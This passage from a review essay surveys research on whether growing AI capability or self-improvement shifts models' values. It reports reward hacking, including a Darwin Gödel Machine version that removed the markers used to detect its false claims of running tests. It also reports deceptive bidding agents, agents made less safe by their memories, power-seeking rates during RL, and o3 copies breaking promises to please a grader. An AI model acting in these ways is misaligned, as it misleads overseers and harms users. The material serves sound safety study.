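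One reason for caution is that Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, so a model may readily cite benefits to users whatever its actual motive. An answer that gave both curiosity and usefulness as reasons would also have been excluded. And wanting facts about oneself is a narrow kind of curiosity, since a model could have no interest in its own details and still love mathematics.

### Scale and value priorities beyond one company

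The results on choices described so far come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Two projects from 2025 studied the choices of models from several developers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of possible events and checked whether the choices fitted a single consistent ranking. The choices of larger models fitted such a ranking better, and the rankings of more capable models were more alike.

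The first result fits Taylor's point that intelligence makes preferences more consistent, but consistency doesn't favour any particular value. The growing similarity between models is closer to what the hypothesis predicts, because it suggests that capable models arrive at similar values. But large models also learn from much the same text, so they might become more alike because they learn it more thoroughly.

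The second project, LitmusValues, by Chiu and colleagues, infers a model's priorities from its choices in dilemmas about how an AI system should act, such as whether to lie to save someone. The researchers found that these priorities helped predict risky behaviour elsewhere, which makes the choices more significant than answers to a questionnaire.

In the later STONIC study, Chetvergov and colleagues put 3,000 of these dilemmas to their own set of models. In the median set-up, a model chose the action it had rated higher about 74% of the time. The order of the two options affected the choices of all 18 set-ups that met the study's standards for that comparison. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second. The effect was usually small, but it could reverse a close choice, so a ranking based on only one order may partly reflect that order.

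### Why training choices confound the comparisons

When developers make a more capable model, they also change the training data, the instructions and the behaviour they reward. If the new model has different preferences, the cause could be any of these changes rather than its greater capability.

Anthropic deliberately trains its models to be helpful and harmless, and it uses a document called a constitution to describe the character it hopes Claude will have, including curiosity. When a later Claude model chooses tasks that call for invention, it may have become more curious because it became more capable, or because Anthropic got better at producing the character it wanted. Anthropic considers the preference for invention further removed from training than the aversion to harm, which makes it somewhat more informative. But training could still affect that preference indirectly. Developers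 make models better at hard problems largely by rewarding them for solving hard problems, and the same process could also give models a taste for them.

Updates can change a model's values substantially within months. In the Value Portrait tests, the September 2024 version of Mistral Small scored −0.22 on benevolence and −0.02 on achievement, while the January 2025 version scored 0.92 on benevolence and −0.52 on achievement. That change in benevolence is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest Llama models. GPT-4o's benevolence score fell from 0.79 in its May 2024 version to 0.53 in its November version. The size of these changes, and their opposite directions, suggest that capability alone does not determine a model's values.

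Comparing sizes within a family removes only part of the problem. A developer usually trains the members of a family in similar ways, but the same training may have a stronger effect on a larger model. Another approach is to study models before their developers have trained them to behave as assistants. Chetvergov and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models from before and after this training and found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests. But many of the models without this training couldn't follow the answer format, so the result is weak evidence that the training makes no difference.

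A company that tests for harmlessness before a launch will also retrain or hold back a model that does badly. Released models have been through this selection, so their aversion to harm would look steady even if greater capability tended to weaken it.

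## Experiments on AI systems whose goals shift during training or self-improvement

Testing a single system before and after it improves is a cleaner method than comparing successive models. Some of these systems improve through more training, while others keep the same underlying language model and revise their own memory, tools or code. Capability here means success on the tasks the system is improving at.

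### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a coding assistant spends a month improving itself. It now fixes twice as many bugs, but it also writes malicious software it used to refuse to write.

The assistant may have drifted towards doing whatever its developers' tests reward. It may have lost earlier training without anything taking its place, much as people forget a language they no longer speak. The third possibility, and the only one that would be crowding out, is that it acquired a new final value, such as a love of hard problems, that makes it care less about harm.

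These explanations lead to different predictions. If the developers began to reward refusals, an assistant that followed the score would start refusing again. An assistant that had merely forgotten should recover after a small reminder. In an early research agenda on AI systems that train their successors, Pope describes a Meta study in which a model kept almost all of its earlier performance because researchers replayed 1% of the old data. An assistant that loved hard problems would keep looking for them even when easy ones earned a higher score.

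### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The language model inside it stays the same. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies a record of a task it failed and rewrites part of its own code.
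3. The new version attempts a fixed benchmark of programming tasks.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first version. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files and a routine that produced several solutions and chose among them.

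The researchers chose the benchmark, and the score largely determined which versions had successors, so the results don't show that the machine came to value competence. If the researchers had scored the politeness of emails, the archive would have filled up with versions that wrote polite emails. They also wrote in the preference for parents with few offspring, which makes the system explore unusual designs. Because the system couldn't change the benchmark, the experiment doesn't test Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving agent would protect its goals.

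In a side experiment, the agent did drift towards pursuing the score itself. It sometimes claimed to have run software tests it had never run, so the researchers scored versions of it on avoiding such claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring software used to detect the false claims.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

Several studies have measured safety or honesty before and after an agent changed itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that retrained themselves, stored lessons in memory, built tools or rearranged the steps of their work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmful tasks after they had taken notes on harmless web and household tasks.

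*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants that could revise their instructions, memory or tools after feedback, and compared them with copies that couldn't. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their strategy after seeing the results of a bidding round.

| Study | What the system practised | Change in unsafe or dishonest behaviour |
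|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Fixing software bugs | Harmful coding requests carried out: 0.6% to 20.6% |
| Shao and colleagues, order of work | Coding exercises | Harmful coding requests carried out: 54.4% to 83.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Harmless web tasks | Harmful web requests carried out: 37% to 51% |
| Das and colleagues, three models | Assistant tasks (later tasks completed: 35.7% to 47.2%) | Safety failures: 0% to 43.9% |
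| Ying and colleagues, GPT-5 | Bidding (contracts won: 6% to 48%) | Turns containing a deception: 64% to 78% |

The 43.9% figure overstates the usual risk because Das and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their test tasks to find cases in which the self-revising assistant failed and its unchanged copy stayed safe. Across all the versions they tried, the self-revising assistants failed 32% of the time and the copies 24%, which is still a real difference but a much smaller one.

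The agents in the memory experiments became more willing to do harm, even though they had practised only on harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the agents' notes mostly described how to get things done, and hardly ever when to stop. To check that the content of the notes was responsible, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, almost the same share as before it had any notes. Giving an agent more notes at once made it less safe, even though each note was harmless.

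This is fairly close to crowding out, because reminders of success made the agents less cautious. But the model hadn't changed, and without the notes it would presumably have refused as often as before. Maio's reminders of achievement had a similar effect on people. The direction of the change also depended on what the notes said. When they included refusals, the agents did less harm but also began to turn down harmless requests.

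Memory can also lead an agent to pursue high ratings. Shao and colleagues gave leading models a record of which actions had earned good ratings from customers or patients. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the highly rated actions even though these harmed the people they worked for or with. Without the record, none of the models did this. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its behaviour then rapidly got worse.

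Retraining changes the model itself. Shao and colleagues tested models that had been trained on self-generated data and found that all of them had become less safe. An agent trained to use a computer no longer avoided phishing sites. This looks like forgetting, though that may not be the full explanation. A short course of safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before retraining. If the model had merely forgotten how to respond safely, the safety training should have helped more, though it may have been too weak.

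In the bidding experiment, agents used deception to win, which was the goal the researchers had set. They lied in most bids even before revising their strategies. Telling them to develop honest strategies reduced the share of deceptive turns to about 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But Gemini and another model, Kimi K2, told more lies in fewer turns, making more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that had developed strategies without this guidance.

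### Whether reinforcement learning makes models seek power

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results. If instrumental convergence applies to such models, stronger training for success might make them more inclined to gather resources or resist being switched off. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues designed 76 test situations to compare models trained this way with models trained on human feedback. But models from different developers also differ in many other ways.

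*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by presenting the same 76 situations to saved copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different stages of its training.

| Stage of training | Responses showing power-seeking or deception |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
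| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The stage that used pairs of answers is the closest to training on human feedback. By the end of reinforcement learning, the rate had fallen to less than a third of its level at that stage. A larger model from the same family also had a lower rate at the end (22.4%) than after learning from example answers (35.5%). Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers in mathematics and coding do little to encourage a model to seek resources or avoid shutdown.

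The early peak is uncertain, because the two AI models that judged the responses agreed on only 55% of them at step 200. The final drop could also be partly an artefact of the limit on response length, which was 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's reasoning longer, so more of the later responses may have been cut off before the model reached a plan. The test also has no category for seeking knowledge. It covers avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several kinds of deception, all of which could help an agent pursue almost any goal.

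Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task it was trained on. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated game against a partner who always cooperated. The model learned to exploit the partner, and it also behaved more selfishly in other tests, such as deciding how much money to share. In this experiment, self-interest rather than knowledge displaced concern for others.

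### Whether a model follows the score itself

The most direct test of whether models drift towards pursuing the score is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They made two duplicates of each copy and trained each duplicate on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the system that awards the score) rewarded one style of code, while users or developers preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. If a model serves the grader, each duplicate should write in the style the grader rewards in its documents, so the two should write in opposite styles.

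*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that, on some of the coding and alignment tasks, copies from later in training sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The effect stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers.

Højmark and colleagues then put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. Each model had to promise not to use a certain tool and then do a job that required it. The late copy's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more than the early copy's beliefs did.

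This result helps separate the three explanations. The late copy could still be honest when it believed honesty would score well, so it hadn't forgotten how. If it had come to value finishing tasks for its own sake, its beliefs about the grader should have mattered less. However, the test can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

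### Drift within a long task

An agent can also drift from its goal during a single task, without any training. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents an explicit goal and then put them under pressure to pursue competing ones. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some extent. As the record of the task grew longer, the models became more likely to repeat patterns from it.

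*Agent Drift* (2026) describes similar changes in groups of agents that share a memory, where each departure from the intended behaviour makes the next more likely. This could happen with any behaviour, whether or not it involves gaining knowledge. An agent that had spent hours collecting data might continue after the need had passed, and so might one that had spent hours apologising.

### Holding other goals fixed

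The simplest safeguard is an instruction. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and to decide for itself. This lowered the share of harmful requests it carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the 0.6% before it had any memories.

Checking what an agent saves works better. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) studied agents that turn past work into reusable procedures, called skills. For example, an agent that once obeyed a request to send private settings to an outside address may save this as the standard way to set up a project, then do it for a user who never asked. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method on a mix of malicious and harmless tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests.

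Their safeguard, SafeEvolve, deletes or narrows unsafe steps when an agent saves a skill, and ranks skills by risk as well as usefulness when the agent looks for one. It reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also made the agents less useful in those sessions. A second version cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's, so most of the harm was not necessary for the agents' success.

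Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a small language model revise its own answers for up to 20 rounds, stopping if the answers changed too much or broke all the set rules. Scores rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, and the model broke no rules in either. On questions that test truthfulness, scores rose by only 3.8%, and the model broke rules 170 times, most often by inventing facts. The measure of "goal drift" tracks the meaning, wording and format of answers, so correcting a mistake counts as drift. It could also miss a change in goals that doesn't alter the agent's style.

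Another approach is to train for other values alongside capability. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented ordinary reinforcement learning with a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, safety and related behaviour than a model given the same amount of training without this data. Examples from health alone also improved its behaviour in other fields, and it was harder to push into harmful behaviour afterwards. Truthfulness, an epistemic value, therefore grew along with concern for people, as the researchers intended.

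### What each experiment could detect

| Experiment | Drift towards the score | Loss of earlier training | New final value of knowledge or competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, when a version cheats | No, because the model stays the same | No |
| Agents with memories or saved skills | Yes, if past ratings guide them | No, because the model stays the same | No |
| Agents that retrain themselves | Only if researchers change the score | Yes, if a reminder restores the old behaviour | No |
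| Competitive bidding | Yes | No | No, because winning was the assigned goal |
| Stages of OLMo-3 | No | Only with a reminder | No, because the test concerns means |
| Stages of o3 | Yes | Yes, by showing that honesty can return | Only a value strong enough to override the grader |
| Long tasks | No, because nothing rewards the drift | No, because the model stays the same | Only if it persists in a fresh task |

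Researchers could test directly for a new final value by letting successive versions of a self-improving agent spend part of their working time on puzzles that don't count towards the benchmark and teach nothing useful for it. If later versions gave up more of their score to solve these puzzles, neither pursuit of a higher score nor forgetting would easily explain the change. The researchers would then need to check whether those versions also gave up more of their other goals, such as avoiding harm.
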